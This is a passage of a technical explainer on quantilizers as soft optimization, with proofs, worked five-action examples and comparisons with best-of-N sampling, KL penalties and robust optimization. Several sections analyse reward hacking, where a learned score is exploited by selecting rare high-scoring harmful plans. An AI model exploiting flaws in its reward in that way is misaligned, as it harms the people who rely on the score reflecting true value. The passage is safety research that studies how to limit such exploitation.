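The agent has one unit of probability to distribute, and each action a can receive at most γ(a)/q of it. To maximize expected utility, the agent gives the highest-utility action as much probability as this limit allows, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the unit is used up. The last action to receive any probability may get less than its limit.

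The proof takes any policy P that respects the cap and improves it step by step. Let a be the highest-ranked action that still has room under its cap, and b the lowest-ranked action that has any probability. If a ranks above b, move the amount

ε = min{γ(a)/q − P(a), P(b)}

from b to a. The probabilities still add up to 1 and no action exceeds its cap. Expected utility changes by ε × (U(a) − U(b)), which cannot be negative because a ranks above b.

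Each move either fills a or empties b. That action then keeps its probability for good, because later moves involve only actions that rank between the two. With n actions, the process therefore ends after at most n − 1 moves. At that point every action above some place in the ranking is at its cap and every action below it has probability zero, so the policy is the q-quantilizer. No move lowered expected utility, so the quantilizer does at least as well as P. (At q = 1 there is nothing to move, since γ itself is the only policy within the cap.)

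With the five actions and q = 0.2, the caps are 0.1 for E and 0.4 for D, while C, B and A could each hold all the probability. The base distribution γ has an expected utility of 2.48. Moving 0.08 of probability from A to E brings E to its cap and adds 0.08 × 9 = 0.72. Moving A's remaining 0.32 to D brings D to its cap and adds 0.32 × 5 = 1.60. Moving B's 0.30 to C adds 0.30 × 2 = 0.60. The total is 5.40, the quantilizer's expected utility.

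Moving probability from a lower-scoring action to a higher-scoring one raises expected utility, so a policy that gets the same expected utility as the quantilizer can differ from it only in how it divides probability among actions that score exactly at the threshold.

A shorter proof also covers a continuum of actions. Let t be the threshold score. For any policy within the cap,

E_P[U] = t + Σ P(a)(U(a) − t) ≤ t + (1/q) Σ γ(a) max{0, U(a) − t}.

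The inequality holds because an action that scores above t contributes most when its probability is at its cap, and an action that scores below t contributes most when its probability is zero. The quantilizer assigns these probabilities, so it reaches the right-hand side exactly.

Carey starts with any policy, finds its largest probability ratio relative to the base distribution, and sets q to 1 divided by that ratio. The q-quantilizer takes every action above its threshold at least as often as the policy does, so its expected utility is at least as high. A designer can use this comparison to see how much less expected utility any existing method gets than the quantilizer.

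*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same rule for training policies in small steps. It limits how much each update may change an action's probability relative to the previous policy. If an update may lower probabilities freely but raise them by at most a fixed factor, the best update multiplies the probability of every action above a quantile by that factor and sets the rest to zero. When the previous policy is uniform, this is one step of the cross-entropy method, an older optimization technique that repeatedly keeps the best-scoring fraction of its samples.

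### The average of the top fraction

The quantilizer's expected utility is the average of U over the top fraction q of γ's probability. People in finance use the same average for losses and call it the conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall. A bank that calculates it at the 90% level averages the worst tenth of its possible losses, just as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages U over the best tenth of γ's probability.

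Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, gives two formulas for this quantity. Written for utilities, the first is

min over t of { t + (1/q) E_γ[max{0, U − t}] }.

This is the right-hand side of the short proof, minimized over t. Any other t gives a valid but looser upper limit on a capped policy's expected utility. At q = 0.2, for example, t = 2 and t = 6 both give a limit of 6.4, while t = 4 gives the true maximum of 5.4. A designer can therefore estimate a quantilizer's expected utility before running it, by scoring samples from γ and minimizing over t.

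Rockafellar's second formula defines the conditional value at risk as the largest value of E_γ[U × Q] over all nonnegative functions Q that average 1 under γ and never exceed 1/q. Each such Q is the ratio of some policy's probabilities to those of γ, so this maximum is the highest expected utility of any policy within the cap. In finance, the formula gives the worst expected loss if any scenario might be up to 1/q times as likely as the model predicts. A quantilizer chooses its own probabilities, so it can actually apply the reweighting that reaches the maximum.

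Rockafellar notes that the plain quantile, called value at risk in finance, can jump when there are finitely many outcomes. The quantilizer's threshold can also jump, but its expected utility doesn't. In the five-action example, lowering q from 0.101 to 0.099 raises the threshold from 4 to 6 but expected utility only from 6.77 to 6.81. Splitting the boundary action keeps the change smooth, and the definition of conditional value at risk needs a similar adjustment when an outcome falls exactly on the quantile.

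### Other rules with the same worst-case factor

Several popular methods also favour high scores while staying close to a base distribution. To compare them, suppose that U is an action's percentile under γ, so that sampling from γ gives a uniform score between 0 and 1, and that each method is set so that its largest probability ratio is 10.

Best-of-N sampling draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that all N score below percentile u is u^N, so the probability ratio at u is N × u^(N−1), which peaks at N. With N = 10, the average percentile is 10/11 (about 0.909). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) also give the exact probabilities for a finite list in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

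Exponential reweighting multiplies each action's base probability by e^(s × U(a)), where s is the strength of the reweighting, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If U(a) is a percentile distributed uniformly under the base distribution, a strength of about 10 gives a largest ratio of new to base probability of 10 and an average percentile of 0.900.

A less familiar rule gives zero probability to every action below a threshold. Above the threshold, the ratio of the rule's probability to the base probability rises from zero in a straight line. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for language models. If the largest ratio is 10, the line must start at the 80th percentile, and the average is 0.933.

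| Rule | Average percentile | Largest probability ratio | Kullback-Leibler divergence from γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.950 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Straight line above a threshold | 0.933 | 10 | 1.80 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 10 | 1.40 |
| Exponential reweighting, strength about 10 | 0.900 | 10 | 1.30 |

The exchange argument explains this ranking. Best-of-10 reaches the cap only at the top of the range and leaves 35% of its probability below the 90th percentile, where the quantilizer has none. To reach an average of 0.95, best-of-N would need 19 samples, and exponential reweighting would need a strength of about 20. Their largest ratios would then be 19 and about 20, so their worst-case cost would be about twice the quantilizer's for the same utility.

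The policies rank differently by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which the table gives in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The quantilizer is the furthest from γ by this measure. If a designer fixes the divergence at 1.40 nats instead of fixing the largest ratio, the quantilizer must use q = 0.246 and averages only 0.877, while best-of-10 still averages 0.909 and exponential reweighting averages slightly more.

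Exponential reweighting is the exact solution to the problem of maximizing expected utility minus a penalty proportional to KL divergence. A quantilizer instead maximizes expected utility under a limit on the largest ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of the base distribution γ. Which rule uses a score most efficiently therefore depends on how distance from γ is measured. When the cost is unknown and the designer knows only its average under γ, the appropriate measure is the largest ratio.

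The five-action example gives a similar result. Best-of-10 takes E with probability 0.183, D with 0.468 and C with 0.320, and its expected utility is 5.98. Its largest ratio is 9.15, for E, and by Carey's comparison the quantilizer with that ratio has an expected utility of 6.56. Best-of-10's KL divergence here is 1.32. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.40, is an upper bound on this divergence, though researchers often quote it as exact. The gap arises when the same action turns up more than once among the N samples.

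Exponential reweighting has another weakness that the percentile example doesn't show, because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If scores run from 0 to 1 but nearly every action under γ scores close to 0, a strength of 10 can raise a rare high-scoring action to almost e^10, or about 22,000, times its base probability. To guarantee a factor of at most 10 for any distribution of these scores, the designer would have to lower the strength to ln 10, about 2.3, which gives an average of only 0.677 on the uniform percentile. With best-of-N, the ratio never exceeds N for any distribution of scores.

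Exact exponential reweighting also takes too much computation for language models, because it requires a sum over all possible continuations of a text, and their number grows exponentially with length (*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025). That paper approximates the reweighting by running best-of-N with a random number of samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) instead draws a fixed number n of samples and picks one at random, favouring high scores. It proves that the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the exact one shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

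### More samples and reward hacking

In best-of-N sampling, N sets both the amount of computation and the worst-case factor on expected cost, so drawing more samples necessarily weakens the cost guarantee.

If the trading agent's panic plans rank highest under U and have a base probability of one in 100,000, best-of-N picks a panic plan whenever one turns up among its samples. The probability of this is about one in 10,000 with 10 samples, 63% with 100,000, and 99.995% with a million. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N can return only what the base distribution could have produced, but that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. A 0.1-quantilizer that draws a million samples and picks at random from the best 100,000 sets off a panic with a probability of at most one in 10,000, and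 drawing more samples does not raise that limit.

Reward hacking means earning a high score through flaws in the scoring. Huang and colleagues proved how reward hacking limits best-of-N for language models, where a learned reward model scores the candidate responses. Their guarantee has two parts. The first falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows as √N × ε, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples.

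The second part applies the cost bound with the squared error of the score as the unknown cost. Its average under γ is ε², so its average under best-of-N is at most Nε², and the root-mean-square error is at most √N × ε. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the typical error on the selected response could be as large as 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000 it could be 1, and the score might then be uninformative. A q-quantilizer's root-mean-square error is at most ε/√q, however many samples it draws.

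Huang and colleagues also tested this on grade-school mathematics problems, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the base. When best-of-N used the smallest of their four reward models to pick from 8,192 answers, accuracy was about 5.6% lower than with no selection. The straight-line rule, with its penalty tuned, was about 0.9% above the base, roughly within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, the two methods gained 13.1% and 12.4%. The danger of a large N therefore depends heavily on how good the score is, which a designer may not know.

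*Whether or Where?* (2026) expresses the value of best-of-N as a weighted average of the mean true quality at each score percentile, with the weights concentrating at the top as N grows. If the very highest-scoring responses have no better true quality than average, and some N does better than average, then a finite N is best.

As a harsher example, suppose that true quality equals the percentile, except that the top 1% of responses are worthless. Sampling from γ gives an average quality of 0.49. Best-of-10 raises this to 0.81, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.36, and at N = 1,000 it is close to zero. The 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.85. Worthless responses make up only a tenth of the responses it selects from, and drawing more samples does not change that fraction.

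In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) looked for a version of best-of-N that would not get worse with more samples. They maximized the expected score minus a penalty on any probability above M times the base probability, and found that the solution is to sample from the top 1/M of responses. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, though they do not cite Taylor's paper.

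Sriraman and Block use a penalty where Taylor has a hard cap, but the answer is the same. Their scores lie between 0 and some maximum, and the penalty per unit of excess probability equals that maximum. Moving a unit of probability to a better response can gain at most the maximum score, so exceeding the cap never produces a net gain. A weaker penalty can change the answer. In the five-action example with q = 0.1, moving probability from D to E gains 4 per unit, so with a penalty of only 1 per unit the agent would put everything on E.

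The measure of a policy here is its win rate, the chance that its response beats a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting half. Measured by the score used for ranking, the top-1/M rule has a win rate of 1 − 1/(2M), which is the 0.95 in the table for M = 10. Errors in the score reduce its true win rate by an amount proportional to M rather than N.

Sriraman and Block prove that ordinary best-of-N, with N chosen well, already achieves the best possible win rate up to constant and logarithmic factors. That result is too coarse to capture a difference as small as the one between 0.95 and 0.909. Their own rule also requires tuning M, just as best-of-N requires tuning N. They expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever nobody needs the assurance that extra samples will do no harm.

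### Why a small KL divergence does not bound cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots on people's preferences, usually includes a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The earlier example of an agent that takes a one-in-a-million action 1% of the time shows that this penalty does not, in general, limit unknown costs.

The problem gets worse if the action is rarer. With a base probability of 10^−12, the KL divergence is

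0.01 × ln(10^10) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.230 − 0.010 = 0.22 nats.

The divergence has less than tripled, from 0.08, but the expected cost can now be 10^10 times that of γ instead of 10,000 times. Taking the action 0.1% of the time instead reduces the divergence to 0.02 nats and still multiplies the cost by a billion. With a rare enough action, the factor can be arbitrarily large under any limit on the KL divergence above zero. This is because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, weighted by the small probability that the policy takes the action.

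Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. For any heavy-tailed quantity, some policy has an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. Such a policy makes values above a very high level t happen with probability about c/t, which adds roughly c to the average. As t increases, the divergence shrinks towards zero. For light-tailed quantities, they proved that a limit on KL divergence also limits the average.

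It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models gave to thousands of texts and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for a text with an unusually high score. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model, because the base model would almost never write such a text. The KL penalty would have stopped that exploit. But they tested only the scores, and an unknown cost is by definition missing from the score, so its tail could be much heavier.

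Heavy-tailed error can be a problem for quantilizers too. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that samples from γ among all actions scoring above a threshold, which is a quantilizer when there are no ties. If the error in the score is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected true utility falls back toward the base distribution's average as the threshold rises. Taylor's theorem guarantees the highest expected U among policies with the same bound, but in this case the gain in U is nearly all error.

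Each measure of distance can be useful if one knows enough about the cost. Write ρ for the probability ratio P(a)/γ(a). Then for any nonnegative cost,

E_P[c] ≤ (max ρ) × E_γ[c];

E_P[c] ≤ √(E_P[ρ] × E_γ[c²]);

E_P[c] ≤ KL(P‖γ) + ln E_γ[e^c].

The middle line uses the average ratio, which is equivalent to the chi-squared divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a bound of this kind to control errors in learned rewards, and Huang and colleagues' straight-line rule comes from penalizing the same divergence. The last line follows from a pairing in Rockafellar's article between KL divergence and the logarithm of an average exponential.

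If the action with base probability 10^−12 has a cost of 10^12, the average cost under γ is 1, so the first line still limits a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost to 10. The average squared cost is 10^12, so the middle line gives a limit of about three million. The last line is useless because it involves e raised to the power 10^12. Even if no action could cost more than 1, the last line would be useless for the 0.1-quantilizer, whose KL divergence of 2.30 is already above the maximum cost. It would then be informative only for a policy with a smaller divergence. At 0.22 nats, for example, it limits the expected cost to about 0.24 if the average cost under γ is 0.01. A KL penalty that keeps the divergence small is therefore a reasonable safeguard against moderate harms, while the cap on the ratio also protects against rare and enormous ones, provided that their average under γ is small.

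### Weighted sums of utility and probability

An agent that gets a bonus for ordinary actions, the compromise mentioned earlier, picks the action that maximizes

U(a) + λ ln γ(a),

where a larger λ gives more weight to being ordinary. As Carey objected, such an agent has no cost guarantee on a continuum, because it always settles on a single action. Changing λ changes which action the agent picks but does not make it spread its choice.

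With the five actions, the agent always takes E if λ is below about 2.6, C if λ is between 2.6 and 4.3, and A above that. It never takes D or B. The ratios for E, C and A are 50, 5 and 2.5. Because the list is finite, these policies do have cost guarantees, but two of them get less expected utility than a quantilizer with the same guarantee. Always taking C gets 4, while the quantilizer with a factor of 5 gets 5.4. Always taking A gets 1, while the quantilizer with a factor of 2.5 gets 4.2.

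When the options form a continuum, the weight λ may have no effect. For example, if the agent picks a number from 0 to 1, its utility is that number, and γ is uniform, then every number has the same density and gets the same bonus, so the agent picks 1 for every λ.

This objective looks a lot like a KL penalty, but they differ by one term. For a policy P on a finite list,

E_P[U] − λ KL(P‖γ) = E_P[U + λ ln γ] + λ H(P),

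where H(P) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. The weighted sum leaves out the entropy, so nothing rewards the agent for spreading out. With the KL penalty, the best policy is exponential reweighting with a strength of 1/λ. In the example with numbers between 0 and 1, setting λ = 0.1 gives a strength of 10, and the largest probability ratio falls from infinity to about 10.

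## Quantilization as the best reply to a worst-case cost

The optimality theorem assumes a given q, but a designer is more likely to start with some idea of how much harm ordinary behaviour does. Suppose the designer can put an upper limit k on the expected unknown cost of sampling from γ, and knows nothing else about the cost. The designer can then compare policies without first fixing q, by judging each policy by the worst cost that limit allows.

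For this purpose the cost c(a) is the amount by which U overstates action a, so the action's true utility is V(a) = U(a) − c(a). The comparison is a game between the agent and an imaginary adversary:

1. The agent chooses a policy P.
2. The adversary, who knows P, chooses any nonnegative cost c for which E_γ[c] ≤ k.
3. The agent draws an action from P and receives U(a) − c(a).

The guaranteed value of P is its expected true utility when the adversary chooses the most harmful cost available.

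### The adversary's choice

Raising the cost of an action a by 1 uses γ(a) of the budget and lowers the agent's expected utility by P(a). Each unit of budget spent on a therefore does P(a)/γ(a) of damage. The adversary can do no better than to spend everything on an action a* with the largest ratio, setting c(a*) = k/γ(a*). This gives

guaranteed value of P = E_P[U] − k × max P(a)/γ(a).

As with the cost guarantee, a policy that ever takes an action γ never takes has no guaranteed value, however small k is.

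Policies with the same largest ratio have the same worst-case expected cost, so the best of them has the highest expected utility. By the exchange argument, that policy is a quantilizer. The policy with the highest guaranteed value, called the minimax optimal policy, is therefore a q-quantilizer for whichever q maximizes E_Q[U] − k/q.

The table works this out for the five actions A to E, with a small budget and a larger one.

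| Policy | Expected utility | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value, k = 0.1 | Guaranteed value, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 2.48 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.48 |
| q = 0.6 | 3.47 | 1.67 | 3.30 | 1.80 |
| q = 0.3 | 4.93 | 3.33 | 4.60 | 1.60 |
| q = 0.2 | 5.40 | 5 | 4.90 | 0.40 |
| q = 0.1 | 6.80 | 10 | 5.80 | −3.20 |
| Maximizer | 10 | 50 | 5.00 | −40.00 |

With k = 0.1, the best choice is q = 0.1. The maximizer comes second because the budget is so small that even a cost concentrated on E can be at most 5. With k = 1, that cost rises to 50, and the best agent is a cautious one that avoids only A and takes every other action 1.67 times as often as people do.

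### A cost that no policy can beat

When k = 0.1, 5.8 is the most any policy can guarantee. To see this, suppose the adversary puts a cost of 4.2 on E and 0.2 on D, which uses the whole budget, since 0.02 × 4.2 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.1. E and D are then both worth 5.8, and the other three actions are worth 4 or less, so even an agent that knows the cost in advance can't get more than 5.8.

The 0.1-quantilizer gets at least 5.8 against every cost, and no policy gets more than 5.8 against this cost. Neither side can improve on its choice, so the two choices form a Nash equilibrium. With k = 1, the adversary lowers E, D, C and B to 1.8 and leaves A at 1.

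The levelled cost can be read as the cost the designer would face if the apparent advantage of the top-scoring actions over the next best were entirely an error in U. The budget determines how far down the ranking such an error could reach.

### An estimate that is accurate on average

Taylor's post of January 2016, the one with the paperclip factories, arrives at the same game from a different starting point. There U is an estimate of the true utility V that may be too high or too low, and the designer knows only that it is fairly accurate over the base distribution:

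E_γ[|U(a) − V(a)|] ≤ k.

The adversary never gains by making V higher than U, because that would use up some of the budget and help the agent. So only cases where U overestimates V matter, and the game is the same as the one already solved.

Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which is worth 0. Acting with probability x multiplies the guaranteed value by x, so the agent should either always act or never act. It acts only if the best quantilizer has a positive guaranteed value. In the five-action example with k = 2, the best policy is imitation, which guarantees 0.48, so the agent acts. With k = 3, the best guarantee is −0.52, so it does nothing.

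In this version, k seems more measurable. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, objects to choosing q from a cost limit because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. A limit on the average error of a learned utility estimate is easier to obtain, because the designer can set aside some examples during training, compare the estimate with people's judgments on them, and apply a standard statistical inequality.

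But the inequality applies only if the errors have a known maximum, and a rare error can be enormous. If a designer checks 1,000 plans drawn from the trading agent's base distribution, there is a 99% chance that none of them sets off a panic.

The guarantee also depends on whether the limit applies to the size of the errors or to their net average. Carey uses the net average, so when U underrates one action, other actions can do more harm without exceeding the limit. If U never underrates an action by more than b, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but its guaranteed value falls by b(1 − q)/q. With b and k both 0.1, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 4.9 instead of 5.8.

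### A limit on the cost, or a price for it

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in AI alignment, has written the designer's problem in two forms. In the constrained form, the agent maximizes E_P[U] while keeping its expected cost at or below some limit C, for every cost whose average under γ is at most 1. Setting C = 1/q gives the problem of the previous section. In the penalized form, the agent maximizes the lowest possible value of

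E_P[U − ηc], over all nonnegative costs with E_γ[c] ≤ 1.

Here η corresponds to the budget k, since multiplying a cost that averages 1 by η gives a cost that averages η. Kosoy suggests setting η to the average amount, under γ, by which U overestimates true utility. The value of the game is then a lower bound on the agent's expected true utility.

The constrained form maximizes expected utility subject to a limit on worst-case cost. The penalized form subtracts a fixed multiple of worst-case cost from expected utility and maximizes the result. Both pick policies from the same frontier, which consists of the policies with the highest expected utility at each worst-case cost. Quantilizers make up that frontier.

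Kosoy calls the two forms almost equivalent, and the five actions show how they differ. The frontier, plotted against the largest probability ratio, is made of straight segments that meet at corners, including q = 0.3 and q = 0.1. A constrained agent with a limit of 5 quantilizes at q = 0.2, which lies on the segment between those corners. In the penalized form, q = 0.2 is among the best choices only when the penalty weight is exactly 0.28. At that weight, every q from 0.1 to 0.3 has a guaranteed value of 4. At any other weight, some corner is strictly better. A penalized agent therefore seldom has to split an action at the boundary.

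### Why randomizing helps

An ordinary maximizer never gains by acting at random, because the expected utility of a random choice is the average of the expected utilities of the actions in it, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023) opens with a proof of this and concludes that if an agent has a utility function and a separate rule that makes it randomize over worse actions, it would do better by its own utility function to rewrite itself and delete the rule.

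Guaranteed value behaves differently because it is a minimum over many possible true utilities. With k = 0.1, always taking E guarantees 5 and always taking D guarantees 4.75, but the 0.1-quantilizer, which takes E one time in five and D otherwise, guarantees 5.8. If the adversary puts the whole budget on E, the cost of 5 applies only a fifth of the time. If the adversary puts it on D, the cost can only be 1.25, because D is more common under γ. Removing the randomization would lower the guarantee to 5, so an agent that cares about guaranteed value has no reason to do it.

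An infrafunction, the term in the post's title, is a set of candidate utility functions evaluated by taking the worst. The post also proves that an agent with an infrafunction can revise it as events unfold so that the agent never expects to gain by adopting a different goal. The revision depends on what the agent would have done in situations that didn't arise, which is awkward to track. One reader objected that the assumed bound on the error hides the hard part of keeping such an agent stable, since the bound holds only if plans that build a maximizer are already rare under γ or harmless.

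The hedge works only if the adversary must set the cost before the agent draws its action. If the adversary could wait for the draw, the quantilizer would face a cost of 5 whenever it drew E and 1.25 whenever it drew D, and its expected net utility would be only 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 4.75 = 4.8. Always taking E would then be best.

Economists disagree about how people treat this kind of randomization. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, model a person who dislikes uncertainty about probabilities and avoids randomizing beforehand because it adds uncertain events to worry about without providing a hedge. For the quantilizer, the order in the original game seems right in most cases, because what people care about is already settled when the agent draws its action, even if nobody has written it down. A stock market, for example, does not become more fragile in response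 to a random number generator. The order would be wrong if somebody could see which action the agent had drawn and arrange harm to fit it.

### Other limits on the error

An average is only one way to measure how wrong U might be. The main theorem of *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* covers a whole family of measures, with an exponent p of at least 1. The designer assumes that

(E_γ[|U − V|^p])^(1/p) ≤ ε,

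which says that V lies in a ball of radius ε around U. At p = 1 this is Taylor's average error. At p = 2 it is the root-mean-square error, which counts large errors more heavily. As p grows without limit it becomes the largest error on any action that γ can take.

If ρ is the probability ratio P(a)/γ(a), the guaranteed value of a policy is

E_P[U] − ε × (E_γ[ρ^s])^(1/s), where 1/p + 1/s = 1.

The policy with the highest guaranteed value gives each action a probability proportional to

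γ(a) × max{0, U(a) − b}^(p−1),

for some threshold b. At p = 1 the exponent is zero, so every action above the threshold keeps its base probability, apart from a common factor, and every action below it gets nothing. This is a quantilizer. At p = 2 each action above the threshold gets extra weight in proportion to how far above it scores, which is the straight-line rule that Huang and colleagues use for language models. In the limit of large p the highest-scoring action takes all the probability, and the agent maximizes U over the actions that γ allows.

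For the five actions, suppose p = 2 and ε is about 1.02. The threshold is then 4. E scores 6 above it and D scores 2 above, so E's probability ratio is three times D's, and the agent takes E with probability 3/7 and D with probability 4/7. This guarantees a true utility of 4. Under the same limit, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 3.58 and the maximizer 2.79.

At the other extreme, where U is off by at most ε on every action, the maximizer is the best policy. The most harmful thing the adversary can do is subtract ε from the utility of every action, which lowers every policy's expected utility by ε and does not change their ranking.

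The average error is never larger than the root-mean-square error, which is never larger than the maximum error. For a given ε, Taylor's assumption is therefore the weakest in the family, and the quantilizer suits a designer who can guarantee the least about U. A designer who also knows that ordinary behaviour contains no huge errors can put more probability on the actions that U ranks highest.

*Infrafunctions Proofs*, a companion post, derives the penalty from Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of two norms. It argues for the shape of the best policy only at what it calls a "physics level of rigor": if two actions both have some probability, moving a little from one to the other must gain nothing. The levelled cost completes the proof for a finite list of actions and a finite p above 1. The adversary lowers U to the formula's threshold b wherever U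 is higher, which makes the size of the error exactly ε. No policy can then get more than b. The policy in the theorem guarantees b against every V in the ball, because its probabilities make Hölder's inequality an equality for that cost.

The p = 2 case has turned up in reinforcement learning as well. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, suppose that a designer knows the correlation r between the given reward and the true one under a reference policy. For two scores in standard units, a correlation of r means a mean squared difference of 2(1 − r), so the assumption is again about squared error. The agent then maximizes

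r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

where m is its expected given reward in standard units and χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. In five test environments, agents trained this way had better worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier method that penalized the divergence alone.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* leaves open what sort of uncertainty would make an agent reweight actions exponentially by score. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) had already answered this in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. For a single choice, their adversary may lower some rewards and raise others, provided that E_γ[e^(βc)] ≤ 1, where c is the amount by which a reward is lowered (negative if it is raised) and β is the strength of the reweighting. Exponential reweighting is the best reply to that adversary.

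At equilibrium, this adversary leaves the agent indifferent among all the actions it takes. With β = 1, all five actions are worth 6.19, so E loses 3.81 and A gains 5.19. The exponential heavily penalizes large costs, even on rare actions, so the adversary cannot come close to imposing a cost of 50 on E, which an average budget of 1 would allow. This also shows why a KL penalty gives little protection against rare and enormous harms.

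### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

No real adversary looks at the agent's policy and then makes the action it is most likely to take the harmful one. If the unknown cost were 0.1 on every action, the maximizer would get 9.9 and the 0.1-quantilizer 6.7. By choosing the quantilizer, the designer would give up 3.2 of expected utility to protect against the possibility that high-scoring actions carry hidden harm.

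Gillen replies that this coincidence becomes more likely as the agent optimizes harder. The actions at the very top of the ranking are disproportionately those scored too high by mistake, so the gap between the worst case and the actual result should shrink as q approaches zero. This seems right for flaws like the trading agent's, which raise the scores of harmful plans. The argument is weaker for harms unrelated to the score, which are about as common in the top fraction as anywhere else.

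One proposal in the discussion of Taylor's 2015 post was to restrict the adversary to costs that a computer could learn and evaluate efficiently. The reasons were partly practical. Nobody knows a tractable way to play the full game when q is too small for sampling, and the designer cannot train an agent against a cost that nobody observes. With a restricted class, the designer could train two systems together, one proposing costs and the other choosing actions. Taylor suggested a similar setup, in which a second system bets on whether a given action came from the agent or from γ.

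The guarantee then covers only costs in the class, which can weaken it considerably, because the best reply can again maximize within any group of actions that those costs do not distinguish. Suppose that every cost in the class is the same on D as on E. With k = 0.1, the highest such cost on E is 1, since D must have the same cost, and an agent that always takes E is guaranteed 9. But if the true cost is 5 on E alone, which the original budget permits, this agent gets 5.

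Liu and colleagues tested a second version of their method that restricts the adversary. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, with unknown weights, so the adversary can change only the weights. A designer can then interpret the worst-case reward by seeing which features the adversary weights against the agent. The restriction helps only if the features include whatever the original reward left out.

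A softer approach keeps the adversary but charges for implausible choices. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), the agent has a probability distribution over the reward of each response, and the adversary pays a KL penalty for departing from it. The response's effective reward r̃ is then

r̃ = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where β now sets the price of departing. A response that is equally likely to earn 10 or 0 has an effective reward of about 4.9 at β = 100, 2.8 at β = 5 and 0.7 at β = 1. The adversary treats each response separately, so this kind of pessimism changes the ranking but gives the agent no reason to randomize.

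An agent can also have reason to randomize without judging policies by their worst case. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* points out that the agent could instead score a policy by the weighted geometric average of its expected utilities under the candidate utility functions, as in Nash bargaining. Suppose one of two actions is worth 10 and the other 0, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. Choosing either action outright scores 0, because it is worth 0 under one of the candidates. Tossing a coin has an expected utility of 5 under both, so it scores 5. A reader of the post suggested another compromise, judging a policy by the worst 10% of possibilities instead of the single worst.

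The most serious alternative is to model the error. If the designer knows how errors in U are distributed, the agent can calculate each action's expected true utility given its score and take the best one, without assuming an adversary or randomizing. *AISC team report: soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), by a group that worked with Gillen at the research programme AI Safety Camp, takes this approach and concludes that maximizing expected utility is always best if beliefs about true utility are correct.

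The agent's resulting behaviour can look quite unlike maximizing U. In one of the group's examples, true values follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the errors are normal with a spread that varies randomly from action to action. Very high scores mostly come from a large spread, so they are weak evidence of true value, and the best actions have only moderately high scores. In another example, the errors come from several sources with different averages, and expected true value rises and falls repeatedly as the score increases. A quantilizer would suit neither case because it accepts every action above its threshold.

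Gillen's method falls between the two approaches. It replaces Taylor's limit on average error with a limit on how improbable the true utilities are under the agent's learned beliefs, averaged over γ. The agent still maximizes its worst-case utility, but the adversary can now move utilities further from their estimates on actions whose utility is very uncertain. The best policy is often a quantilizer, but it excludes the actions with the highest estimated utility when those estimates are too noisy.

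A designer who models the error needs the model to be right exactly where there is least evidence. In the earlier example, true quality equals the percentile except in the top 1%, which is worthless. A designer who knew this would have the agent always pick from just below the 99th percentile, for a quality of 0.99, while the 0.1-quantilizer gets 0.85. But if the worthless part is actually the top 2%, the fixed choice gets 0 every time, and the quantilizer still gets 0.75. The AI Safety Camp group reached a similar view of its own proposal, that an agent maximizing expected utility under approximate beliefs is again maximizing a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to the beliefs.

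## What the fraction q trades away

Under a cost budget k, a quantilizer's guaranteed value is the average utility of the top fraction q minus the worst-case cost, k/q. Lowering q raises the average utility because the agent drops the lowest-scoring actions it was still taking, but it also raises the worst-case cost because the agent takes the remaining actions more often.

Suppose scores are uniform under γ, anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and k = 0.02.

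| q | Average utility | Worst-case cost k/q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.02 | 49.98 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0.04 | 74.96 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.2 | 94.80 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 1 | 98.00 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 2 | 97.50 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 20 | 79.95 |
| 0.0002 | 99.99 | 100 | −0.01 |

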